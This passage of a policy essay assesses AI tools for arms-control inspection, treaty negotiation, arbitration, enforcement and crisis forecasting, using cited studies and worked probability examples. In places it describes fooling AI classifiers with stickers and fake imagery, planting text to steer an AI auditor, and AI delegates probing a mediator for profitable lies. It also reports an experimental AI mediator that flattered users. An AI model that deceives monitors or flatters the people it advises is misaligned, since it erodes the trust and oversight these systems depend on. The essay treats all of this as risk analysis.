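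AI also helps with concealment. Researchers have fooled image classifiers with small stickers, and a similar trick might make a classifier mistake a tank for a delivery truck. AI can add fake buildings and roads to satellite pictures. Analysts may detect the fakes, but in a dispute over troop movements, the few days they need could give the cheating state enough time. Once some pictures are fake, analysts also have to check many real ones. The same methods could protect legitimate secrets, but Vaynman expects them to be even better at hiding violations.

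Vaynman finds that, overall, AI makes arms-control agreements less likely, whereas small satellites make them more likely. The finding about AI combines two effects. AI should make it easier to reach agreements that states can check from outside, but harder to reach agreements that depend on access. For the second type, Vaynman suggests that rivals build a specialised tool together from the beginning, so that both know its limits.

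### Satellites and AI after New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A few months before it expired, *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposed replacing on-site inspections with satellites and AI.

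The two governments would first reaffirm the old limits, resume exchanging data about their weapons, and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. Next, each side would make its weapons easier to see from space. Morić and Korda call this "cooperative technical means".

| Weapons | What the host would do | What a satellite could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Open the doors at a time the rival chooses | Whether a silo holds a missile | A decoy or cover inside the silo |
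| Bombers | Paint a code on each aircraft | Which bombers are at which base | What each bomber carries |
| Mobile launchers | Mark them and expose them at their base | How many are at the base | Launchers out on patrol |
| Warheads on a missile | Uncover the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads | The largest number of warheads the missile could be carrying | Whether a cone holds a warhead or is a decoy |
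| Warheads in storage | Put sand, chains or concrete blocks across the exits | Whether heavy vehicles have moved | The removal of a few weapons |

AI would do most of the monitoring. At an air base, for example, radar satellites would take images at night and through cloud, and an algorithm would find, classify and count the bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a sharper optical satellite to the same aircraft. Human inspectors, working remotely, would then read the painted codes and compare them with the declared locations. Near storage sites, radar can detect ground movements of a few millimetres, and AI would alert the inspectors to unexplained traffic. A joint commission would handle disputes, so people would still decide whether an odd pattern was a violation.

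There is good evidence that satellites can catch large violations. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended New START, the United States government still had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. In 2021, analysts outside government took about two months to find hundreds of new missile silos in northern China. The evidence is much weaker for small violations. Morić and Korda say it is unknown whether commercial satellites can reliably tell a loaded silo from an empty one. They expect confidence to approach the level under New START as inspectors learn each base's routines, but they reached this view by studying images of existing sites, not by testing the procedures.

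The plan meets the standard of demonstrable limits much better than most uses of AI do. The host chooses what to uncover, and a camera hundreds of kilometres away can't see how a warhead is built. But the plan's use of AI creates two weaknesses.

Vaynman warns that a model is easier to fool if a rival supplied its training data. In arms inspection, the rival would decide how its weapons look. If every declared bomber has a large painted code, a classifier may learn to identify bombers by the code and miss one without it. Inspectors could reduce this risk by training the model on pictures taken before the agreement and testing it on images with the codes edited out.

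Russia and China rely on mobile launchers as an important part of their second-strike capability, partly because they are hard to find. Clear, labelled pictures of launchers at their bases would be excellent for training software to find them on patrol. Morić and Korda's plan would let crews remove the markings before leaving, but the launcher's shape would still be visible. Neither side could make the other delete its satellite images. The plan is meant to calm both sides but could increase the fear of a disarming strike, so it is safer to start with silos.

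Such a system currently has no agreed limits to check. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the presidents of China, Russia and the United States agreed on 19 November 2026 to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement set out no steps towards limits. President Trump wants a new deal to include China. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has less reason to accept limits, since it has more than 600 warheads while the other two have more than 5,000 each.

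Adding China would also break with precedent. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) studied 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found ten clauses that protect a rival's satellites and other monitoring from interference, all of them in treaties between two parties.

### A confidential AI auditor

Satellite images can't show what is in a laboratory's records or on a company's servers. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes an AI auditor for such cases. The two sides would agree on a list of questions, such as whether a factory had made more than a permitted number of missile engines. The auditor would read all the host's files and ask for any that seemed to be missing. Both sides would get its answers and its judgement of whether the host had given it proper access. The operators would then delete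 the host's files from the auditor's servers.

If this worked, B would learn whether A had complied and almost nothing else. Weapons scientists have tried to do the same for warheads. They have designed information barriers, which take a measurement but hide the sensitive part, and methods for confirming that two objects are identical without revealing their properties. An AI auditor could answer many more kinds of question than these tools can, but that flexibility makes it harder to prove what it will do.

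Each side would distrust a computer supplied by the other. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) addresses this problem for a narrower task, confirming that a data centre ran only the work it declared. Devices would record the data centre's network traffic, and computers from both sides would repeat the declared work and cross-check the results. Two copies of an AI auditor could similarly run on separate machines, one trusted by each side. Different answers could mean that somebody had tampered with one of them, but comparing answers would not reveal a flaw that both copies shared.

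Even an honest auditor can be wrong if the files are false. A host with good AI could invent years of consistent emails and invoices, or plant text designed to steer the auditor's answers. Forethought suggests building prototypes that try to tell a real set of records from a counterfeit one. But the host may have a better model than the auditor. If the two sides take eighteen months to vet a model, and time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, then by the auditor's first day of work the newest model's time horizon will be 32 times as long as the auditor's (2^(18/3.6) = 32). The auditor would need evidence the host can't rewrite, such as satellite records of deliveries to the factory.

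The answers can also reveal secrets. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one possibility from about a million, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. If B could choose each question after hearing the previous answer, it could quickly narrow down the location of a hidden site. The two sides would have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often the auditor answers them.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that any AI system for arms inspection needs "filterability", meaning that the host can check for itself what a monitor collected, kept and disclosed. The paper cites a method that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but notes that this doesn't show the method would work against a hostile state.

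Forethought accepts that the most useful versions are hard to build because they would have to be extremely reliable. It suggests starting with commercial uses, such as proving to investors that a company is viable without showing them its detailed accounts. That seems sensible, because a mistake would lose money rather than start a war. However, companies rarely face an opponent with a state's resources, so success in business would be weak evidence that the auditor was ready for arms control.

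### An AI system for the Biological Weapons Convention

In September 2025, President Trump promised the United Nations that the United States would lead other countries in policing the Biological Weapons Convention, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but it has never had an inspection system. The United States rejected a proposal for one in 2001, after years of negotiation. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, therefore saw the announcement as a real change of position, and Russia called the idea "brilliant".

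Fluegel had seen no further action by December 2025. On 7 December 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the convention's working group that the treaty still had no means of verification, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the administration has revived some biosecurity work after earlier cuts, but protecting a country from an attack is a different task from checking whether other countries obey a treaty.

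Biotechnology is much harder to inspect than missile silos. An American Minuteman silo is about 24 metres deep and nearly 8 metres wide, and digging one produces roughly 1,100 cubic metres of earth. Loading a large Russian missile takes about 12 hours and needs heavy vehicles. A fermenter sits indoors and can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Daley uses this example, from work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, to show that inspection is harder when, as with biotechnology, weapons are difficult to tell from civilian products and the technology is built deeply into ordinary industry.

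AI doesn't remove either difficulty. Satellite images can't show what is growing in a tank, and an AI auditor reading a laboratory's records may find the same experiment whether the purpose is a vaccine or a weapon. Access would also expose trade secrets at sites unrelated to weapons, and drug companies would object even if their governments did not. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that measures must also cover threats to agriculture and equipment, which would add more sites to monitor.

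Fluegel reports that experts disagree about how useful AI would be for verification, but none expects it to solve the problem alone. AI could scan public information for hints of a secret programme, or help poorer countries prepare the voluntary reports that the convention invites. Disease surveillance might detect an attack, but only after it had happened. These uses are worthwhile, but they fall far short of the promised system that could show a state is complying, so someone choosing what to speed up should not count on getting that system.

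### Most alarms would be false

Inspection systems look for rare events, so even an accurate one produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a system checks 500 sites every week and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1 per cent of checks. Over a year, that is 26 false alarms from 26,000 checks. If there is one real breach a year and the system has a 95 per cent chance of detecting it, about 3.5 per cent of alarms are real (0.95 ÷ 26.95).

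One breach a year is a pessimistic assumption. If the chance of a breach in any year is only one in ten, about one alarm in 275 is real. A leader who treated every alarm as proof of cheating would almost always be wrong, and might destroy a treaty that both sides were keeping.

Follow-up checks change this a great deal. Suppose each check clears 95 per cent of the false alarms it receives and confirms 90 per cent of the real alarms.

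| Stage | False alarms left per year | Chance that the breach is still flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 26 | 95% | 3.5% |
| After one follow-up | 1.3 | 85.5% | 40% |
| After two follow-ups | 0.065 | 77% | 92% |

Each follow-up also gives the cheat another chance to escape detection, so the probability of catching the breach falls from 95 to 77 per cent. These figures assume that the checks make independent mistakes. If melting snow makes a compliant storage site look busy, a second model studying the same radar image will probably make the same mistake as the first. A useful follow-up relies on different evidence, such as an optical photograph, a visit or an explanation from the host. Morić and Korda note that on-site inspections rarely uncover violations directly, and that a host's refusal to cooperate or explain is a better sign of cheating.

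There are too few inspections to settle every alarm. New START's 18 inspections a year would not have covered the 26 false alarms in this example. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who are designing a treaty on AI itself, want some alarms to trigger an inspection automatically, because states have tended not to demand one when the suspect had a powerful ally. But if this rule applied to first alarms, inspectors would spend nearly all their time at innocent sites. It would make more sense to apply it to alarms that a remote check has failed to rule out.

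By the same arithmetic, monitoring works better against large violations. If a state cheated at 20 sites, the system would raise about 19 real alarms alongside the 26 false ones, so 42 per cent of alarms would be real. Inspectors would probably notice the unusual number of alarms before confirming any of them.

### Better analysis also leaks more

Daley uses a dispute from early 1963 to test whether better analysis would solve the problem if inspections are scarce because hosts fear them. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, but the Americans wanted seven. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover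 underground tests.

According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not the results of technical calculations. Technology could still have narrowed the gap. If 100 tremors a year looked suspicious, seven inspections would have covered 7 per cent of them, and three would have covered the same share if better analysis had cut the total to 43.

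Daley thinks AI could undo such a gain. A host that fears what AI might infer from its data will provide less of it, which makes the other side less sure that the host is complying. Better software can make up for some of the missing data, but it also lets the other side infer more, so the host becomes even more cautious. The host also has to consider what future models could learn from data it hands over today.

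Politicians can worsen the conflict between inspection and secrecy. In the debate over a nuclear test ban, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but estimates of how easy it would be depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents could choose the ones that made cheating look easiest. To satisfy such critics, a government has to demand more access, which increases the inspected state's fear of spying.

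Daley's article is about limits on training AI models, and it gives an argument rather than evidence of how often this cycle happens. Vaynman's work also contains a good reply. If a rival's satellites have already found a base, letting inspectors visit it reveals less. AI may expose so many secrets from outside that hosts have less left to protect.

Which effect is stronger depends on how much an inspection adds to what the rival already knows. Inspecting a missile silo adds little, because satellites have already found the silo and everyone knows what it is for. Inspecting a biological laboratory or the patrol routes of mobile launchers could reveal the very information the rival lacked. AI inspection therefore looks most promising for large, fixed weapons, although it is also least needed for them.

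### Signs that an inspection tool is failing

One early sign of trouble is a growing backlog of unchecked alarms. Inspectors who know that nearly all alarms are false may start dismissing them all without looking, including any real one.

The two sides can also test the system by staging violations. Each government could occasionally move an undeclared launcher, after telling a neutral body, and see whether its rival notices. If the system often misses these staged violations, or finds only equipment that looks like what the host normally displays, it was probably trained on misleading data. Timing matters as much as accuracy, because an alarm is of little use after the violator has gained the advantage.

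If the host adds covers, delays or new restrictions each time its rival upgrades the software, the upgrades may be reducing access more than they preserve it. If critics on the inspecting side demand more access after every clean result, no result will satisfy them. And if a government uses inspection data to choose military targets, its rival has good reason to withdraw.

The two countries' military plans are the most important sign of whether the inspection tool works. If B still buys weapons to match the worst that A could be hiding, B doesn't believe the inspections, and the tool has not lowered the risk of war, however accurate it is.

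## Judging AI for negotiation, arbitration and enforceable promises

Inspection is only useful once rivals have an agreement to inspect. They have to find terms that both prefer to fighting, settle arguments about what the terms mean, and keep the deal even when one of them could gain by breaking it. AI might help with each task, but the tasks address different causes of war. Searching for terms addresses private information, issues that look indivisible, and mistakes. Arbitration can stop a quarrel over the rules from becoming a crisis, but only making promises hard to break addresses the commitment problem.

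### Finding a deal both sides prefer

In Forethought's design sketches, each side has an AI delegate. The delegate reads the relevant documents, asks its government about anything important that is unclear, and builds a model of what the government wants. It then chooses a negotiating strategy and consults the government on important choices it can't confidently make alone. The delegates talk through a neutral AI mediator, which receives each side's confidential position without passing it on, searches for terms both sides would like, and proposes them. The governments decide whether to accept. A trusted third party would run the mediator. Where the stakes are higher, both sides could instead read its code, and cryptography would protect it.

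Suppose A and B dispute a strait and an island. A puts 70 of its 100 points on the strait and 30 on the island, and B does the reverse. Each is too optimistic and thinks it has a 65% chance of winning both places in a war. Each would also lose 10 points from the fighting itself, so it values war at 55 points. Sharing both places equally would give each side only 50, so they fight. If A takes the strait and B takes the island, each gets 70 and neither wants a war, although they still disagree about who would win. They might miss this trade because neither wants to be the first to admit that it cares less about one of the places. A confidential mediator could spot it without revealing either side's priorities to the other.

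People can already experiment with such systems, but Forethought thinks two of the technical problems are hard. The first is security, which isn't yet good enough for high-stakes talks. If A would accept as little as 50 and B would pay up to 70, B could steal A's instructions, offer 51 and refuse to go higher. The second is that nobody knows how to make a delegate reliably serve its user's real interests instead of pleasing the user in the short term.

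### Experiments with AI mediators

An early system, the Habermas Machine (Tessler and colleagues, 2024), helped groups of people who disagreed about social and political questions. It wrote several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them, and used the predicted rankings to choose one. More than 5,000 people took part, and they tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators. But they only had to agree on the wording of a statement, without giving anything up.

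Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, tested AI on the step before a negotiation, when a mediator talks to each party alone. They asked 38 students to prepare for an imaginary dispute with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Each student talked for eight to ten minutes with either an AI system or a professional mediator. On a five-point scale, trust in the mediator rose by about 0.65 in both groups, and confidence in a good outcome for everyone rose by 0.8 with the AI and 0.7 with the professionals. The AI's typical error in inferring what the students cared about was 36 per cent lower than the professionals'. Neither the AI nor the professionals left the students feeling significantly better prepared to understand the roommates' side.

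The AI was also too affirming, which could be a serious fault in a crisis. It affirmed what the student had said in 36.6 per cent of its messages, compared with 18.9 per cent for the professionals. After talking to the AI, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important (up 0.20), whereas those who had talked to a professional rated them as less important (down 0.36). A separate AI module checked every message but rejected only 2.6 per cent, because each bit of encouragement looked harmless on its own. Bergen and Kraus then told the system to challenge vague answers and to ask what would happen if a roommate saw things differently. With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8 per cent, but the rise in trust was smaller and no longer statistically significant. People may prefer an adviser that makes them less willing to compromise. No negotiation followed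 either study, so it is unknown whether the preparation would have led to better deals.

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, did run the negotiation. Each of 164 people played an online seller in an angry dispute over a basketball jersey, with an AI model as the buyer. A refund, two bad reviews and apologies were at stake.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
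|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58.0% |

A difference this large would often arise by chance (p = 0.53). If an AI mediator really cuts failures from 54 to 47 per cent, an experiment would need about 800 disputes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

Hale and Gratch also scored each outcome by how much the two sides got of what they wanted. On this measure, the AI's advantage over the human mediators grew when the two sides' priorities differed more, giving them more to trade, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The test also left out the disputes without a mediator, so it can't show whether an AI mediator finds better terms than the two sides would find alone. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that the AI suggested trade-offs more often, at 38 per cent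 of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the untrained mediators.

The firmest result was that negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell after the AI mediator spoke, from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but did not fall significantly after a human mediator spoke. However, another AI model scored the messages, and its scores agreed with those of human readers moderately well for anger but not at all for fear.

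### How far this is from diplomacy

Hale and Gratch gave the mediators in the jersey experiment lists of both sides' priorities. Rival governments would hide or distort theirs, so the experiment left out the hardest part of the problem. The sellers had little to lose, answered to nobody, and couldn't attack the buyer or break the deal afterwards. A government's negotiator has to satisfy generals, allies and voters, and may be dealing with a rival of several decades. Outperforming untrained volunteers is also weak evidence that an AI would outperform the professional diplomats a government could use instead. In the benchmark *SoCRATES* (2026), AI agents act out the disputes, which makes it easy to test mediators on many kinds of conflict, but researchers can't learn from it how frightened people would respond.

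The clearest public example from real diplomacy is of AI helping one side. In November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, an envoy of the Russian president, described asking AI to draft a diplomatic agreement and then asking how to make it better reflect Russia's position. The Russian news agency АПН, in *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026), noted that it was unclear whether Dmitriev meant a Russian model, since he had recently talked about his conversations with Grok, an American one. An envoy who types a draft treaty into a foreign company's model may reveal his country's position.

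Dmitriev was using something like Forethought's delegate, but without the neutral mediator. If both sides use AI this way, each will have better arguments for its own terms, and if the AI also flatters its user, each will be less willing to compromise. Using AI this way might still help if the drafts make each side's real concerns clearer.

There is little other evidence of use. The AI Negotiation Forum, which brings together practitioners and researchers, surveyed negotiators in October and November 2026 and will discuss the results in January 2027. António Guterres told the UN Security Council in November that technology can support mediation but can't replace the human relationships and trust that peace depends on (Arcia, 2026, *ONU expresa preocupación por efectos de IA en procesos de paz*). He also warned that a faked voice message or video could derail a peace process. A channel that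 carries offers between AI delegates would therefore need a way to prove who sent each offer.

### Why even a perfect mediator would miss some deals

Even a mediator that both sides trusted completely and that never leaked a secret would fail to find some deals that both sides would prefer to no deal. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for a buyer and a seller of a single item. Their theorem applies when each side knows only its own value for the item, neither can be sure that a worthwhile sale exists, both are free to walk away, and nobody else puts in money.

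Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A sale is worthwhile whenever the buyer's value is higher, and the gain is the difference between the two values. If every worthwhile sale happened, the average gain would be 1/6, or about 0.167, counting cases with no sale as zero.

Suppose the mediator asks both sides for their values and sets the price halfway between them. Against an honest seller, a buyer with a value of 0.8 gains 0.16 on average by telling the truth and 0.21 by claiming a value of 0.53, because the lower price on most sales outweighs the loss of a few sales. The seller has a similar reason to exaggerate, and when both misreport, some worthwhile sales fail.

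The mediator can remove the reason to lie only by giving up some good deals. The best possible procedure goes ahead with a sale only if the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's. If d is the difference between the values, its average gain is:

∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to d = 1, which is 9/64, or about 0.141

That is about 84 per cent of the full gain. Each lost sale would have brought only a fairly small gain, but 44 per cent of worthwhile sales don't happen. Between states, a small gain means a narrow bargaining range, and a missed deal may mean a war. The 84 per cent figure includes only what the two sides care about and leaves out the harm to everyone else.

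A cleverer mediator can't beat this limit, because the loss comes from the incentive to lie and not from poor searching. A trusted mediator can help the two sides get close to 84 per cent, since ordinary haggling may do worse. To do better than that, it has to change the conditions of the theorem. There are several ways to do this:

- **Check the facts.** If a confidential AI auditor can confirm what a side claims, that information is no longer private.
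- **Bring in money.** An outsider would have to add 1/6 on average to make every worthwhile sale happen, which is as much as the sales themselves are worth. Countries that a war would harm might gladly pay, though this could tempt states to stage disputes.
- **Settle many issues together.** If the two sides have fifty issues to settle, the mediator can let each call only ten of them vital, so exaggerating one means giving up another.
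- **Propose terms that suit every case.** Suppose A's minimum is somewhere between 30 and 50 out of 100, and B's is between 20 and 40. A split of 55 to 45 satisfies both whatever they are hiding.

When war would be ruinous, as it would be between nuclear rivals, each side will accept less to avoid it, so a split that suits every case is more likely to exist. The rivals may still not agree to it, because each hopes for more.

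Forethought accepts that lying to the mediator will sometimes help a negotiator, but hopes to design systems where lying rarely helps, helps only a little, or helps in cases that are hard to predict. Unpredictability might deter human negotiators, but it looks much weaker against AI delegates, which could simulate the mediator thousands of times to find out which lies work.

### Settling disputes under a deal

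Even a good agreement leaves some things unclear. A treaty that limits deployed launchers, for example, may not say whether launchers under repair count. If country A believes they don't and country B believes they do, B may see three extra launchers, conclude that A is cheating and start to arm.

Before any dispute, Forethought's automated arbitrator would read the agreement, explain how it understands the main terms, get both sides to confirm this, and point out ambiguities while they are still easy to fix. When a dispute arose, it would gather records, interview each side, and consider the case in light of legal precedent, ordinary morality and each party's own judgment. Simulated advocates would argue the points on which reasonable views differ. The arbitrator would then rule, giving detailed reasons, and carry out the ruling automatically using money held in escrow. The loser could pay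 a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger one for human auditors, and could finally go to court. Regular audits of a sample of cases would help to keep the system trustworthy.

Agreeing on meanings in advance is the step that would transfer most easily to treaties, because it needs no authority over either side and human lawyers can check the result. The later steps are harder. Forethought says that AI systems don't yet know how to handle conflicting digital evidence about what happened in the real world, which is often what rival states disagree about. It also says that a full version would need a degree of provable fairness that it considers out of reach today. Hale and Gratch warn that AI mediators may take an overly Western view of a dispute, which would be a problem in arbitration between the United States and China. If both sides relied on the same underlying model, they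 would also share its blind spots.

Forethought suggests having an AI arbitrator rule on the same cases as ordinary arbitrators, without its rulings counting. Rival states could do the same with old treaty disputes. These tests could begin now, and they would show whether the system tends to favour one side before anyone relied on its rulings.

Commercial arbitration works partly because courts will enforce the result, but no court can reliably enforce a ruling against a great power. Even so, countries that would hesitate to impose sanctions alone may act together if a respected arbitrator has publicly found a breach. This works only while other countries are strong enough for their sanctions to hurt.

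### Making a promise hard to break

Cotton-Barratt goes further and proposes an AI agent that both sides understand and that is powerful enough to enforce its own rulings. In the earlier commitment problem, A's chance of winning would rise to 0.9 next year. War would then be worth 80 to A, so it would gain 20 by breaking a 60–40 split. If the agent could impose a loss of more than 20 on A, A would keep its promise, and B would have no reason to attack now.

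The penalty has to be larger if A might escape it:

penalty needed = gain from breaking the deal ÷ chance that the penalty is carried out

The penalty must be more than 40 if A has an even chance of escaping it, and more than 200, twice the value of the whole prize, if A has a 90 per cent chance. The further ahead A gets, the better its chance of escape, so the promise is weakest when B most needs it. How A would escape depends on who holds the power to punish it.

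| Who holds the power | How the penalty would work | How a state far ahead might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Other states | They impose sanctions or use force after a ruling | Deter or defeat them |
| A neutral country | It holds A's assets and gives them to B | Do without the assets or seize them |
| Devices inside A | A's chips stop working without the agent's approval | Replace or reprogram the chips |
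| The agent itself | It commands its own weapons | Build stronger weapons or take over the agent |

In every case, somebody has to be strong enough to resist A. Nuclear deterrence is the best reason to think somebody would be. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* adds that ethical and political constraints kept the United States from using its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the world. But B would be very unlikely to start a nuclear war over a modest breach, so A could break the deal in small steps.

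An automatic response would make B's threat more believable. Some states already have systems designed to retaliate even if an attack disables their command networks. Connecting such a system to an AI arbiter would be extremely dangerous, because a single false finding could start the war. Guterres told the Security Council that bringing AI into nuclear command invites catastrophe and that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons.

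Errors are a problem with milder penalties too. If an arbiter rules once a month and wrongly finds a breach in one in 200 rulings, it has a 45 per cent chance of punishing an innocent state at least once within ten years. Appeals would catch some of these errors, but would also give a real cheat more time. If A needs only a few months to pull decisively ahead, a slow appeal could make the penalty useless.

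Cotton-Barratt thinks the world is far from being able to trust such an agent, and this seems right. Both governments would have to understand the system and believe nobody had tampered with it. They would also have to give it power over their own country, which national pride makes especially hard. And an agent strong enough to restrain the leading state could threaten everyone if it malfunctioned or someone captured it.

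It is probably easier to limit A's growth while the two sides are still close in strength. If A's chance of winning rose only to 0.7, war next year would be worth 60 to it, no more than the deal already gives it, so no penalty would be needed. A could, for example, put some of its new computing power under joint control in small steps, with B checking each step before making a concession of its own. AI could help plan and monitor these steps without having power over either government. But A has to agree to give up part of its lead, and it may refuse.

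### When better coordination does harm

A technology that makes promises believable does the same for threats. In the original example, A would accept anything above 50 and B could give up to 70. If A can bind a machine to attack unless A gets 69, B's best choice is to concede. B might respond by binding itself too. If A has committed to fight unless it gets at least 65, and B unless it keeps at least 40, their demands add up to 105 when only 100 is available, and they go to war although a peaceful split existed.

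One safeguard would be to let an arbiter penalise only states that have agreed to the penalty. A state could get around this rule by depositing money that it loses if it fails to attack, which would make its threat to attack more credible. The arbiter would therefore also have to refuse any contract that rewards harm to an outsider. A well-run arbiter may be able to do this, but a state that wanted to extort others could build a copy that accepts such contracts.

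Confidential systems could also help people conspire. Forethought's examples include price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots. Two states might secretly plan an attack on a third, each with less fear than today that the other would back out or reveal the plan. Requiring parties to disclose that they are negotiating, but not what they discuss, would make this harder, though conspirators would presumably use a system without that requirement.

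Forethought still expects that speeding up some versions of these tools would do more good than harm. It argues that without better coordination, competition will probably push AI developers to race ahead, and that some of these tools may be close to necessary for a safe transition. It favors carefully chosen projects over a general speed-up. However, it isn't yet confident which versions are best, and it has found no convincing analysis by anyone else.

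The case for careful design is much stronger for negotiation aids than for enforcement technology. A mediator that can only suggest terms is of little use to an extortionist, who needs a way to commit to a threat. The main danger of negotiation aids is unequal access, since a state with a much better AI delegate could take most of the bargaining range. Offering both sides the same tool would reduce that danger. Enforcement technology is harder to make safe because its power to bind people makes it both useful and harmful.

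Binding promises can also preserve bad terms. A weak state might sign an unfair treaty under pressure and be unable to change it decades later, or a treaty might forbid something that later turns out to be essential for safety. Expiry dates and review clauses would help, but they weaken the promise. If a treaty ends in ten years and B expects to be much weaker by then, B has the same reason to fight before the treaty expires as it would without one.

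## Judging AI that forecasts and advises leaders in a crisis

Inspectors, mediators and arbiters need the consent of both rivals, but a government can use advisory tools to improve its own judgement without asking anyone, so these tools could come into use earlier. They are suited to preventing wars that start because leaders misread a situation or wrongly expect a quick victory. However, a government could also use them to plan an attack, and bad advice could cause the kind of error the tools are meant to prevent.

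### Forecasts and scenarios on demand

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a forecasting service that would be as easy to use as a search engine. If a minister asked whether a rival was about to attack, the service would turn this into questions with definite answers, such as whether the rival's troops will cross a certain border within thirty days. For each question, it would find similar past cases, look for recent information and estimate a probability. It would then explain the results, including how the precise questions differ from what the minister meant, and warn the minister where its track record is weak.

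A second tool explores scenarios. The user describes a situation and a possible action. AI models play the governments involved, while another model, the "game master", determines the results of their choices. The system runs the scenario hundreds of times and reports how often each outcome occurred and which decisions affected the outcome. Forethought also imagines a tool that would suggest several motives for a rival's latest move, with the evidence for each.

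These tools could weaken the belief in a quick victory, because such a victory usually needs several things to go right. If a plan has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the whole plan has a 33 per cent chance. A leader who is truthfully told by a general that every step is likely to work may wrongly conclude that the whole plan is likely to succeed. A tool that multiplied the probabilities would expose the mistake. It could also base its forecast on more than the most recent success. Brookings suggests that Vladimir Putin may have expected the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 to go almost as easily as the seizure of Crimea in 2014.

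Good advice won't stop a leader who gains from war. One reader of *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, an essay that applies Fearon's ideas to forecasting, pointed out that a dictator may start a war to silence opposition at home, and that even losing can help him consolidate power.

### How good the forecasts are

Forethought judged in February 2026 that AI systems were comparable to strong human forecasters, and AI has improved quickly since. A tool can be useful without beating the best experts, because most decisions rely on intuition and commentary. Progress should continue, since forecasts are easy to score once the outcomes are known, and developers can train models on the scores.

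A good average record may not carry over to a crisis. Forecasters are calibrated if events they call 20 per cent likely happen about 20 per cent of the time. Forethought warns that current models are inconsistently calibrated and often fail to detect when a question is unlike anything in their training. Past cases help least with such questions, which include some of the most important ones.

War between great powers is also so rare that a forecaster can hardly build a record on it. Suppose one model puts the yearly chance of war at 1 per cent and another puts it at 3 per cent. Both will look right in nearly every year. If 3 per cent is correct, each year of records adds, on average, this much to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the better model:

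0.03 × ln(0.03 ÷ 0.01) + 0.97 × ln(0.97 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.013

The total has to reach ln 20, or about 3, for the evidence to favour that model by 20 to 1. That takes roughly 230 years, or about 325 if 1 per cent is the correct rate. The two rates are those in the earlier model of the period of elevated risk, so a forecaster couldn't tell from its own record whether the danger had passed. Records from other pairs of countries would help only as far as those countries resemble the two rivals.

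Conflict early-warning models estimate where fighting is likely to break out or get worse. Researchers can train them on civil conflicts because there have been many. But a country that had fighting last month will probably have it next month too, so a model can score well without predicting any new conflicts. A high score on civil conflicts is weak evidence that the model could predict a war between nuclear powers.

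Early warning is more promising over days or weeks, when it can detect preparations for an attack. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* argues that early-warning systems make a surprise attack less likely to succeed, and that prediction tools will probably favour defenders. The paper acknowledges that its evidence may be biased, because governments advertise their defensive systems and hide their offensive ones.

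Scenario tools are harder to test than forecasts. Nobody can check a story about 2030 until then, and a coherent story can be persuasive without being informative. Developers can give a historical crisis to a model that has no knowledge of later events and see whether the real outcome appears among its scenarios. But a bias in the game master would affect every run, so running the scenario hundreds of times would only make the biased result look more certain.

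### When a better forecast makes war more likely

Suppose A and B again dispute a prize worth 100, war would cost each side 10, and both think A has an even chance of winning. Each values war at 40, so both would accept any split that gives each at least 40. Then A acquires a forecasting system that puts A's chance of winning at 75 per cent, and A now wants at least 65. B hasn't seen the forecast and has no reason to take A's word for it, so B still wants at least 40. These demands add up to 105, so no split can satisfy both, even if the forecast is accurate.

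If B saw the same forecast and believed it, B would value war at only 15 and could accept any split that gave A between 65 and 85. Sharing forecasts therefore makes war less likely when the two sides disagree about who would win today.

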